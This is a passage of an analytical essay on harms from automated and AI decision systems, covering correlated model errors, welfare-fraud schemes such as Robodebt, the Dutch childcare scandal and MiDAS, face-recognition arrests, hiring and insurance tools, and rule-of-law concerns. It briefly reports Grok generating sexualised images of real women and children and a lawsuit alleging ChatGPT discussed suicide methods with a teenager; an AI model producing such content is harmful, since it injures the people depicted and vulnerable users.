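Models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

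People turned away by one institution usually try another, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that this protects them far less when the decision-makers make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

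Some of that 20% may be weak candidates any sensible employer would reject. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. They gave ten models pairs of invented applicants who differed in skills, career and signs of race, sex and age, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% after post-training, the later stage in which developers make a model useful. Most of the rise came from models agreeing about qualifications. But the rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40, against 14.5% for younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. These were fairly small open models reading short profiles, so the direction of the result is more informative than its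 size.

An error can also do great damage in total while each victim loses little. Carlini finds it plausible that using models beyond their abilities will cause a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. Each person would lose only a few dollars, so hardly anyone would sue.

### Who has to prove it, who is to blame and who pays

Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Without it, the burden of proof shifts from the office to the claimant, who has to show that she didn't cheat even though she can't inspect the system. Raji and colleagues recount that when people with disabilities in Idaho asked how the state had calculated cuts to their assistance, officials called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its release.

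Handling appeals properly requires staff, and paying them uses up the savings that made automation attractive. Narayanan describes a recurring pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make every final decision.

A language model can write a fluent justification for any refusal, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision. Agents may be easier to investigate because they can keep logs of their actions. *Acting with AI* proposes using these logs as the main evidence in court, but this would help an injured person only if she could obtain them.

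Even with a log, it may be hard to say who was at fault. Suppose an outdated address triggers a fraud flag. A data broker supplied the address, a vendor trained the model, the office set the score that triggers a flag, and a caseworker clicked "approve". Each can blame the others. *Acting with AI* warns that unless courts find a way to divide the fault, either victims will go without compensation or developers will face liability they can't predict. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, list unclear responsibility among 50 sources of society-wide risk drawn from the academic literature, but they don't judge how likely any of them is.

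The harm often falls on people who neither sold nor bought the system. An employer who uses a poor screening tool saves interviewers' time, while the tool's errors harm applicants. In Hand's terms, the seller or buyer would pay B while somebody else suffers L, so they have a reason to skip a precaution even when it is well worth its cost. Liability law can correct this by making them pay for L too. The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

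### A worked example

Suppose the welfare office from the earlier example replaces its points formula with a trained fraud detector. The office has 1,000,000 claimants, and 2% of them commit fraud. The detector catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the honest, so a salesman could truthfully call it 95% accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
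| Honest | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 people flagged, 49,000 are innocent, or about 73%. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraudsters. For at least half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of honest claimants.

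The flag is still useful. A flagged claimant has a 27% chance of being guilty, compared with 2% for claimants overall, and checking 67,000 files at random would find only 1,340 fraudsters. If a flag only starts a review, and the reviewers are competent, most innocent claimants lose just some time and privacy.

Now suppose benefits are $800 a month and a flag stops payment until someone reviews the file two months later. The office withholds $78.4 million from people who have done nothing wrong. It could avoid this by continuing to pay until the review. The review happens either way, so this would cost at most the $28.8 million paid to the guilty in those two months, some of which the office could recover. If payments stop, the innocent eventually get their money, but back pay doesn't undo an eviction. If one in twenty of them loses their home, there will be 2,450 evictions. Even if the office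 recovers none of the money paid to the guilty, continuing to pay is worthwhile if each eviction does more than about $11,800 of harm.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that courts should compare burdens and losses person by person, starting with the people who stand to lose most on each side. The precaution costs each of ten million taxpayers less than $3, while a claimant risks losing her home. On this view, stopping payments first would be negligent even if evictions were so rare that the precaution's total cost exceeded the losses it prevented.

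The other mechanisms add to the harm. If human reviewers approve one wrong flag in ten, 4,900 honest people lose their benefits. If the office ran the detector every month and the errors fell at random, about 46% of honest claimants would face at least one false flag within a year. If the errors instead came from something stable, such as irregular wages, the detector would flag the same 49,000 people every month.

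### An accurate system with an unjust purpose

A system can also do harm without making mistakes. For example, a government could use AI to identify everyone who attended a peaceful protest in order to punish them. Carlini worries about this kind of surveillance. It used to require many human watchers, who cost money and might refuse the work or talk to the press, and he expects AI to remove both obstacles.

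The negligence test works poorly in this case because the government counts the punishment as a benefit, not a loss to guard against. Most people would call it misuse, but the officials would deny that they were wronging anyone. Narayanan makes a similar point about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. He argues that even without that disparity, people could object to jailing someone for a crime they might commit later.

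Whether people are negligent depends on how carefully they pursue an aim, but we first have to judge whether the aim respects people's rights. This distinction matters as AI improves, because more accurate systems reduce the harm from mistakes but also make unjust aims easier to achieve.

### People also make mistakes

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which using machine predictions about defendants awaiting trial cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model alone outscored doctors, though giving doctors access to it didn't significantly help them. Refusing to use a system that makes fewer mistakes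 than people do may be negligent.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a standard proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average of all the humans and AI systems doing it. Courts would not have to work out what happened inside the model. But as AI takes over more of a task, the average increasingly reflects AI's own record. The average also doesn't show who suffers the harm.

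A fair comparison of human and AI decisions has to cover the whole procedure. If people can appeal a caseworker's decisions but not a detector's, the lack of appeal may do more damage than the detector's error rate. The errors being compared also need to be of the same kind. One large study of American employers found discrimination against Black applicants, but the amount varied greatly between firms, so a rejected applicant had some chance of finding a fairer one. If employers shared the same models, applicants could lose that chance even if each model discriminated less than the average employer.

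Besides relying on unaided human judgment, courts could use a simple formula. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137. A defendant can also check two facts more easily than 137.

A risk tool that outperforms human judgement in a fair comparison may still not be good enough to justify detaining people. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, most defendants should be released, even where a tool would improve on judges' decisions about whom to detain.

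## Violations of individual rights

A defendant jailed because of a forecast loses her freedom and perhaps her job. She may also object that the court wronged her by treating her that way, regardless of what she lost. A right here means a claim that one person holds against another. In 1913, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld described such a claim as paired with a duty. If I have a claim that you stay off my land, you owe me a duty to stay off it. You violate my right when you break that duty without justification, whether or not I end up worse off.

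Loss and violation can therefore occur separately. A baker whose customers leave for a better bakery loses money, but nobody has wronged him. A landlord who lets himself into a tenant's flat, reads her diary and puts it back has wronged her even if she never finds out. Most well-known cases of harm from automated systems involve both, but the distinction affects how we count the harms and how to remedy them. A refund makes up for lost money but doesn't address the complaint of someone whom the state called a cheat without checking.

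### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averages implied that the person had earned too much to qualify, and the person supplied nothing to show otherwise, the government treated the apparent overpayment as a debt.

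Suppose a student has no income for half a year, claims benefits and truthfully reports zero. She then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had A$13,000 in unreported income while on benefits. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need this kind of support.

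The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. There is no overall error rate. The government may have overpaid some of the 433,000, but averaging could not establish whom or by how much. Roughly 202,000 other members of the class action received nothing from the first settlement, mostly because officials had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements.

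The missing error rate matters less for a rights claim than one might think, because even a person who turned out to owe money had a claim against being pursued on a guess. The judge held that a debt must have a proper basis in law before the state asserts and collects it, and the government admitted that averaging alone provided none. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme as saying that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

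The scheme was plainly careless in the ordinary sense. The judge called it a "massive failure of public administration" and wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that many recipients do casual or intermittent work. Asking for payslips before demanding money would have been an obvious precaution. Yet the judge thought the negligence claim was legally weak, because he doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care of the kind they alleged. Their strong claim was for unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. That claim covers the money but does little for the distress. People who objected to the settlement described anxiety, shame at the label "welfare cheat" and, in some families, suicide.

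The judge, on the evidence available in 2021, preferred to explain the affair as a blunder rather than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission began an inquiry in April 2025 and found deliberate deception. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made to it cannot be used in a criminal trial. The scheme began with bad arithmetic, but it lasted partly because officials misled the people responsible for checking it.

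Redress has taken more than a decade from the scheme's start. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, which will divide A$475 million among about 125,000 claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. This settlement reflects evidence that the Royal Commission uncovered after the first. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. The payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

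### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Whereas Robodebt treated everyone's income the same way, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare benefit to scrutinize. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and those with high scores went to an official. Officials then stopped payments and reclaimed large sums, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families fell into debt.

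Nationality was one of the factors that could count against an applicant. The authorities should have deleted records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 they still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection regulator called this "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, and its chairman said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. The regulator's objection does not depend on the model's accuracy, because a Dutch citizen has a right to have her benefit decided without regard to a second nationality, even if it had predicted mistakes on the form.

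Staff at the Dutch tax office also profiled people without using a model. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) covers a separate €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of some 270,000 suspected fraudsters. An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to use nationality and appearance to judge fraud risk. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021.

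The repair operation is generous by Australian standards but very slow. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The ministry told the Dutch senate that this compensation had cost more than €1.7 billion by then (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

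Many parents lost more than the standard sum covers, such as a house or a business. By June 2026 over 20,000 had claimed compensation for these losses, and the ministry expects about 26,000 to do so. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, the responsible minister wrote that the committee originally handling these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. She now aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, using standard amounts where parents accept them. In June the country's highest administrative court found that penalty payments no longer make the state decide on time.

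The exact number of people harmed by the scandal is unknown. A fuller review found about 14,740 victims among parents whom officials had not recognised at a first check. NRC, a newspaper, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The minister rejects this, arguing that the records at issue can't establish who was a victim because they show that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the question would require reassessing everyone, which she refuses to do. Her refusal is defensible because parents were promised certainty, but it leaves the figure of 43,753 open to challenge.

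The figure also doesn't measure harm done by an algorithm. The minister's letter lists the signs that officials treated an individual parent with prejudice, including stopping payments without looking at the case, demanding far too many documents, and refusing benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials did all of these things, and a family could suffer any of them without a high risk score. The model helped decide which families they treated this way, but it is unknown how many of the 43,753 would have escaped without it.

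### Michigan's MiDAS

Of the three cases, only Michigan's has a known error rate. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud, and for almost two years it let the system issue many fraud findings without any human involvement. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of these findings, it reversed 93%. In another group of cases, where staff had some involvement, about 44% of the findings were wrong. Common estimates are that around 40,000 people were falsely accused. The penalties reached four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

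According to a federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks and inferred fraud if she had reported no income for one of them. It then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud.

Like the 73% in the invented fraud detector, the 93% is a share of the accusations, not of all claimants. Still, an agency whose fraud accusations are wrong nine times in ten has a worse problem than the routine errors of a large programme. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A human check halved the error rate, but it remained appallingly high,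 which is consistent with the evidence on automation bias.

### Does Robodebt count as AI?

Critics of AI often cite Robodebt, but there is a good case that they shouldn't, because nothing in the system learned from data. In LSJ's *AI doesn't make decisions the real Robodebt culprit*, the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel says, "It was just computers." On his account, people made a very bad decision and used machines to apply it on a large scale.

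European law would probably support his view. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and give spreadsheets and simple averages as examples. They count a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions as AI. By this test the Dutch model is AI, but Robodebt is not, and neither, probably, is MiDAS, which mostly followed fixed rules. Critch and Krueger's broader definition would cover all three. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* offers a more useful label, since automated decision-making is older than AI and includes systems that merely apply a formula.

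If Robodebt and MiDAS don't count as AI, the argument that AI does serious damage today loses the case with the most victims and the case with the clearest error rate. A critic who cites them as evidence of the dangers of machine learning is overstating the evidence. A law that regulates only AI would then have missed both systems.

If the premise is about what institutions do with automated decisions, the cases are good evidence for it. The Australian and Michigan agencies sent accusations faster than anyone could check them and left the accused to prove their innocence. A trained model would make this easier to repeat. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, published in *Pursuit*, researchers at the University of Melbourne point out that the harm was predictable because the algorithm was so simple. Anyone who had done casual work could find the mistake by hand, but a claimant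 could not do that with a model that has hundreds of inputs.

Van den Hengel adds that AI "wouldn't have made that decision". A good model might have estimated fortnightly incomes better than averaging did, which would have wronged fewer people. But Robodebt would still have been unlawful, because even a good estimate is not evidence that a particular person owes a particular sum.

### Arrests after a face match

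Police use face recognition to compare an image from a crime scene with a database of photographs. The software ranks the most similar faces, and it will usually find a similar face even when the culprit isn't in the database. This becomes dangerous when an officer puts the lookalike in a photo line-up and a witness picks him because he looks like the culprit, since the two errors then appear to confirm each other.

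Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020, after a face recognition match, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The person who picked out his photograph had only watched the security footage. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In a June 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone or put anyone in a line-up based only on a face match.

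The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025, and others have come to light since. Most of the people arrested were Black. Eight is far fewer than 433,000, but it is a minimum, because police often don't tell defendants that a search took place, and nobody publishes the number of searches. Jailing someone for a stranger's crime is also among the most serious mistakes a state can make.

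Facial recognition error rates differ between demographic groups, though the size of the gap depends on the product. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. Many algorithms had the highest rates for African and East Asian faces, while some of the most accurate showed little difference between groups. In December 2025 the British government published tests of a tool that police were using to search custody photographs. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, including 9.9% for Black women.

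A stricter setting reduces all of these numbers but misses more culprits. Choosing the setting therefore means deciding how many innocent people to expose to suspicion, and someone in the police has to make that decision and be accountable for it.

### Hiring and health cover

People usually have fewer claims against a private company than against a government. No one has a right to a particular job, but in many countries applicants have a right not to be rejected by employers for their race, age or disability. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether they also hold that right against the maker of the hiring software.

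Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites run by the software company Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join a collective claim for age discrimination. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the decisions.

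Neither ruling found that anyone had suffered discrimination. According to the court record, Workday said its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. One vendor's error could therefore affect many applicants, but most applications for most jobs fail, and a count of rejections doesn't show which were unfair. In an experiment by Bone and colleagues, language models screened out older applicants more often, which makes the allegation against Workday plausible but doesn't prove that its products discriminate.

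Patients denied health cover have a different kind of claim, because they have paid for insurance under a contract that sets out what they are owed. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and that its medical directors decide on coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed, partly because UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that clinical staff would make the decisions.

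The lawsuit's best-known figure is a 90% error rate, but this covers only denials that patients appealed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but sick and elderly people with strong cases often give up. The figures do suggest that denials are hard to contest. If nine in ten appeals succeed and hardly anyone appeals, many patients are probably going without care they paid for.

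### Sexualised images and chatbots

Generative systems can violate the rights of people who never chose to deal with them. In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and would post the results publicly. Some of the photographs showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, not just those made from photographs of identifiable people.

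The users who requested these images misused the tool, and its developer, xAI, was careless under the negligence test. The harm was foreseeable because "undressing" apps had been notorious for years, and xAI showed that a precaution was available when it restricted the feature in January 2026. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations that month. A woman in such a picture claims a right that nobody make and publish a sexual image of her without her consent. That right is violated as soon as someone posts the image, even if she loses no money or job.

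Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are the hardest to classify. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his isolation and discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

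The right at stake in these cases is less obvious than the loss. The families argue that a company selling a product to children owes them a design that does not worsen a crisis it could have detected. This is narrower than a general duty to prevent suicide, which a chatbot's maker does not have. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would have to decide whether a different design would have saved the child, which the settlements leave unresolved.

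OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that is over a million people a week. Most would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them and harmed others. The figure shows how much depends on the chatbot's design, but not whether it helps more than it harms.

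### What incident counts can and cannot show

Public databases collect reports of AI failures, mainly from the press, and had indexed more than a thousand reports by mid-2025, according to *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson et al., 2025). These databases are good evidence that a type of harm occurs, and they help engineers and regulators see what to test for.

The number of incidents in a database is poor evidence of how much harm there is. One entry might be Williams's 30 hours in a cell and another a scheme that hit 433,000 people. Cases enter a database when a journalist notices them, which favours rich countries, English and visible victims. A job applicant whom a model ranked last without their knowledge will never appear. A rising count also doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. If reported incidents double while use grows tenfold, the rate per use has fallen by 80%, and the doubling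 itself may only reflect greater interest among reporters.

The databases also leave out everyone who fared better under automation than under officials. The bail results that Narayanan cites come from a simulation, but Sabrina Howell and colleagues found a real example in emergency loans to American small businesses during the pandemic. When small banks automated their lending, a larger share of it went to Black-owned firms, probably because loan officers' prejudice had less influence on decisions.

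Michigan itself provides another example. The state allows people to have certain old convictions removed from their records, but they used to have to petition a court, and the legal scholars J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of eligible people had their records cleared within five years. In April 2023 the state began clearing eligible records automatically, and more than a million people benefited. The software applies fixed rules to government databases, much as MiDAS did, but it gives people something they were already legally entitled to, and if it makes a mistake, nobody has to prove their innocence to avoid a fine.

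## Erosion of the rule of law

The victims of Robodebt and MiDAS eventually got some redress because they could go to court and hold a government to its own laws. Many critics of careless AI use worry that this remedy is getting weaker. The rule of law means that general, public and stable rules bind governments and powerful private bodies, and that courts can enforce those rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the rule of law basically requires people in authority to use their power within a framework of established public norms, rather than follow their own preferences or ideology.

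Beyond that, legal thinkers disagree. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew up a well-known list of eight principles, which mostly concern the form of the rules. Waldron, in *Getting to the Rule of Law*, considers procedural principles, such as the right to a hearing, equally indispensable. The British judge Tom Bingham added that officials must use their powers in good faith and for the purpose for which they received them, a rule that Accountability Round Table's *Unpacking the Rule of Law, Accountability and the Public Trust* connects to the idea of public trust. Six requirements cover most of this ground:

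- The rules are general, so they apply to kinds of people and situations and not to named individuals.
- They are public, so people can find out what they must do and what they can claim.
- They are stable enough to plan around.
- Officials apply them as written.
- People can challenge a decision, which takes reasons, a hearing and an independent judge.
- Officials obey the law themselves, even when a court rules against them.

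This list leaves out human rights, which Bingham thought belonged there. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a legal system could satisfy the rule of law and still be deeply unjust. Raz's narrower version is more useful here because it separates the complaint that a decision wronged someone from the complaint that nobody could put it right, which critics of AI often conflate.

Suppose a pension office stops a widow's payments by mistake. She gets a letter with the reason, appeals, and a tribunal restores the payments with arrears. The office broke the law, but she could get its mistake corrected. The rule of law erodes when people lose that ability, because the letter gives no reason, the office has no record of how it reached the result, the tribunal assumes that the computer must be right, or the office ignores the tribunal. A country can therefore have many unlawful decisions and little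 erosion if people can get them corrected. An accurate system whose rare mistakes nobody can correct is worse for the rule of law than one would expect from its error rate.

### From statute to code

In most democracies, a legislature passes a statute and an agency fills in the details, often after publishing a draft and inviting comments. If the agency automates its decisions, somebody has to turn these texts into instructions for a computer. A statute might let claimants deduct their housing costs, for example, but leave unclear whether that includes rent paid to a parent. A caseworker can decide this when a case comes up, but a programmer has to decide it in advance for everybody, and hardly anyone outside the project will see the decision.

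*Technological Due Process*, a 2008 paper by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied health cover to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits found in neither federal nor state law. A newspaper reported the problem, but the state took about two years to fix it. Other rules cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, which violated Colorado law, or gave food stamps to students who didn't qualify. Colorado had tested the system for 20 days in a few counties before using it statewide, and the system went on to make hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

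Caseworkers who noticed the errors entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. By then Colorado had one set of rules in its statutes, another in its software and a third that staff used to get around the software, and claimants could look up only the statutes.

Nobody in Colorado seems to have intended to change the law. Calo and Citron (2020) write in *The Automated Administrative State* that programmers introduced wrong rules into benefits systems more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose. But these rules still changed the law without any legislature's approval. Citron also reports that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard to automate, so automation can influence policy before anyone writes code.

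In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a summary of her book on governments' use of algorithms, Smuha (2026) says that automating legal rules creates a "rule of coders". The law leaves room for judgement so that officials can fit a general rule to an unusual case. When a government automates the rule, a few developers make those judgements in advance, and the official who meets the unusual case has less power to soften the result. The law also becomes less stable, because someone can alter the system with a few clicks without the people affected noticing.

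Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* proposes looking at what a piece of government software does to decide whether it amounts to hidden legislation. US federal law lets agencies set their internal procedures without public consultation, and a tool that only sorts files would fall under that exemption. A mandatory tool that blocks certain arguments, or defines what counts as a complete justification, works much more like a binding rule.

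A model trained on past decisions is harder to check than Colorado's fixed rules, and it is also somewhat at odds with generality. With a few hundred inputs, it can sort claimants so finely that each is practically in her own category and can't point to a similar person whom the office treated better.

### Getting a hearing

A right to appeal does little for someone who doesn't know what to appeal against. In *Rule of Law*, Gowder therefore counts explanation as part of publicity, which requires officials to explain, on reasonable demand, how they applied the rules in an individual case and to listen to arguments about it. Citron found benefits systems that made such explanations impossible because they kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. She also worried that hearing officers would trust the computer, and later experiments on automation bias support that concern.

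Her most original point is that courts judging each case separately can reasonably refuse, every time, to investigate a flaw whose total harm far exceeds the cost of investigating it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest, and the errors that extra procedure would prevent, against the government's burden. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to work out why a system cut a woman's benefits by $3,000. No court will order that for her alone. But if the same flaw hit 10,000 people, they lost $30 million between them, 600 times the expert's fee.

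Class actions help somewhat because they let people share the cost of proving a common flaw. Lawyers brought one in Colorado, and another led to the Robodebt settlements. But class actions work best when someone already suspects that the flaw is common, and a claimant who gets an unexplained letter usually doesn't know that thousands of others received the same one.

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, take the argument much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026). They describe a hypothetical taxpayer whose tax office demands $100,000 and threatens a claim on their home. When the taxpayer objects, they learn that a new AI system found the debt. Officials can't say how, but assume that the system is free of bias and calculation errors. Hartzog and Silbey consider such a demand an arbitrary use of power, because the taxpayer can't hold anyone to account for it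 or tell whether the office would treat a similar person the same way.

They are right about the example, but the example depends on officials accepting the output as a reason. If the office had to list the payments it believed the taxpayer had hidden, the taxpayer could check them against her bank statements, and it would hardly matter whether a person or a model had spotted them first. Hartzog and Silbey would probably call this wishful thinking, because they deny that AI is a neutral tool that institutions could simply use better. They argue that institutions under financial pressure replace people with AI, the remaining staff lose the skill to check it, and the moments at which someone might have objected disappear.

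This danger is plausible, but that is far from showing that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". As evidence of lost skill, the paper cites a survey in which workers said they thought less critically when they used generative AI. The paper doesn't compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. It also says that AI can rarely produce original ideas, which is hard to reconcile with models proving long-open theorems. The tax example holds despite that mistake, because it is just as hard to dispute a debt with a brilliant system that can't or won't explain it.

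### Invented cases in court

People usually turn to the courts when an agency goes wrong, so errors inside the courts matter even when they are few. The best-known kind is the invented citation, a reference to a court decision that does not exist. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of rulings that deal with such material. It includes only cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI, apart from a few that Charlotin adds on his own judgement.

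Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. It grew by about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older rulings that Charlotin found late. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 cases in October, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

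*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. Two New York lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions supplied by ChatGPT, and when the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 he fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people caught since then have been representing themselves. Professionals still do it too, including a senior crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court in London, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

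These numbers are tiny next to the many millions of cases that courts handle a year, and an entry in the database usually means that the legal system worked and somebody caught the error. But even errors that are caught do harm. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a New York judge complains that they waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and harm judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Specialist products don't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI legal research tools made things up in 17% to 33% of tests.

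These errors are more serious when they reach the judgment. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's court of appeals threw the order out in June 2025. The following month two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and other errors. In October they told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

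These are only three rulings, and higher courts or the judges themselves corrected all of them. But in each case, a party read the ruling closely enough to find the mistake. Many tenants and benefit claimants have no lawyer to do that. If a court rules against one of them based on a precedent that does not exist, they will probably assume the decision was correct, and nobody knows how often this happens.

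### Letting AI choose what to cancel

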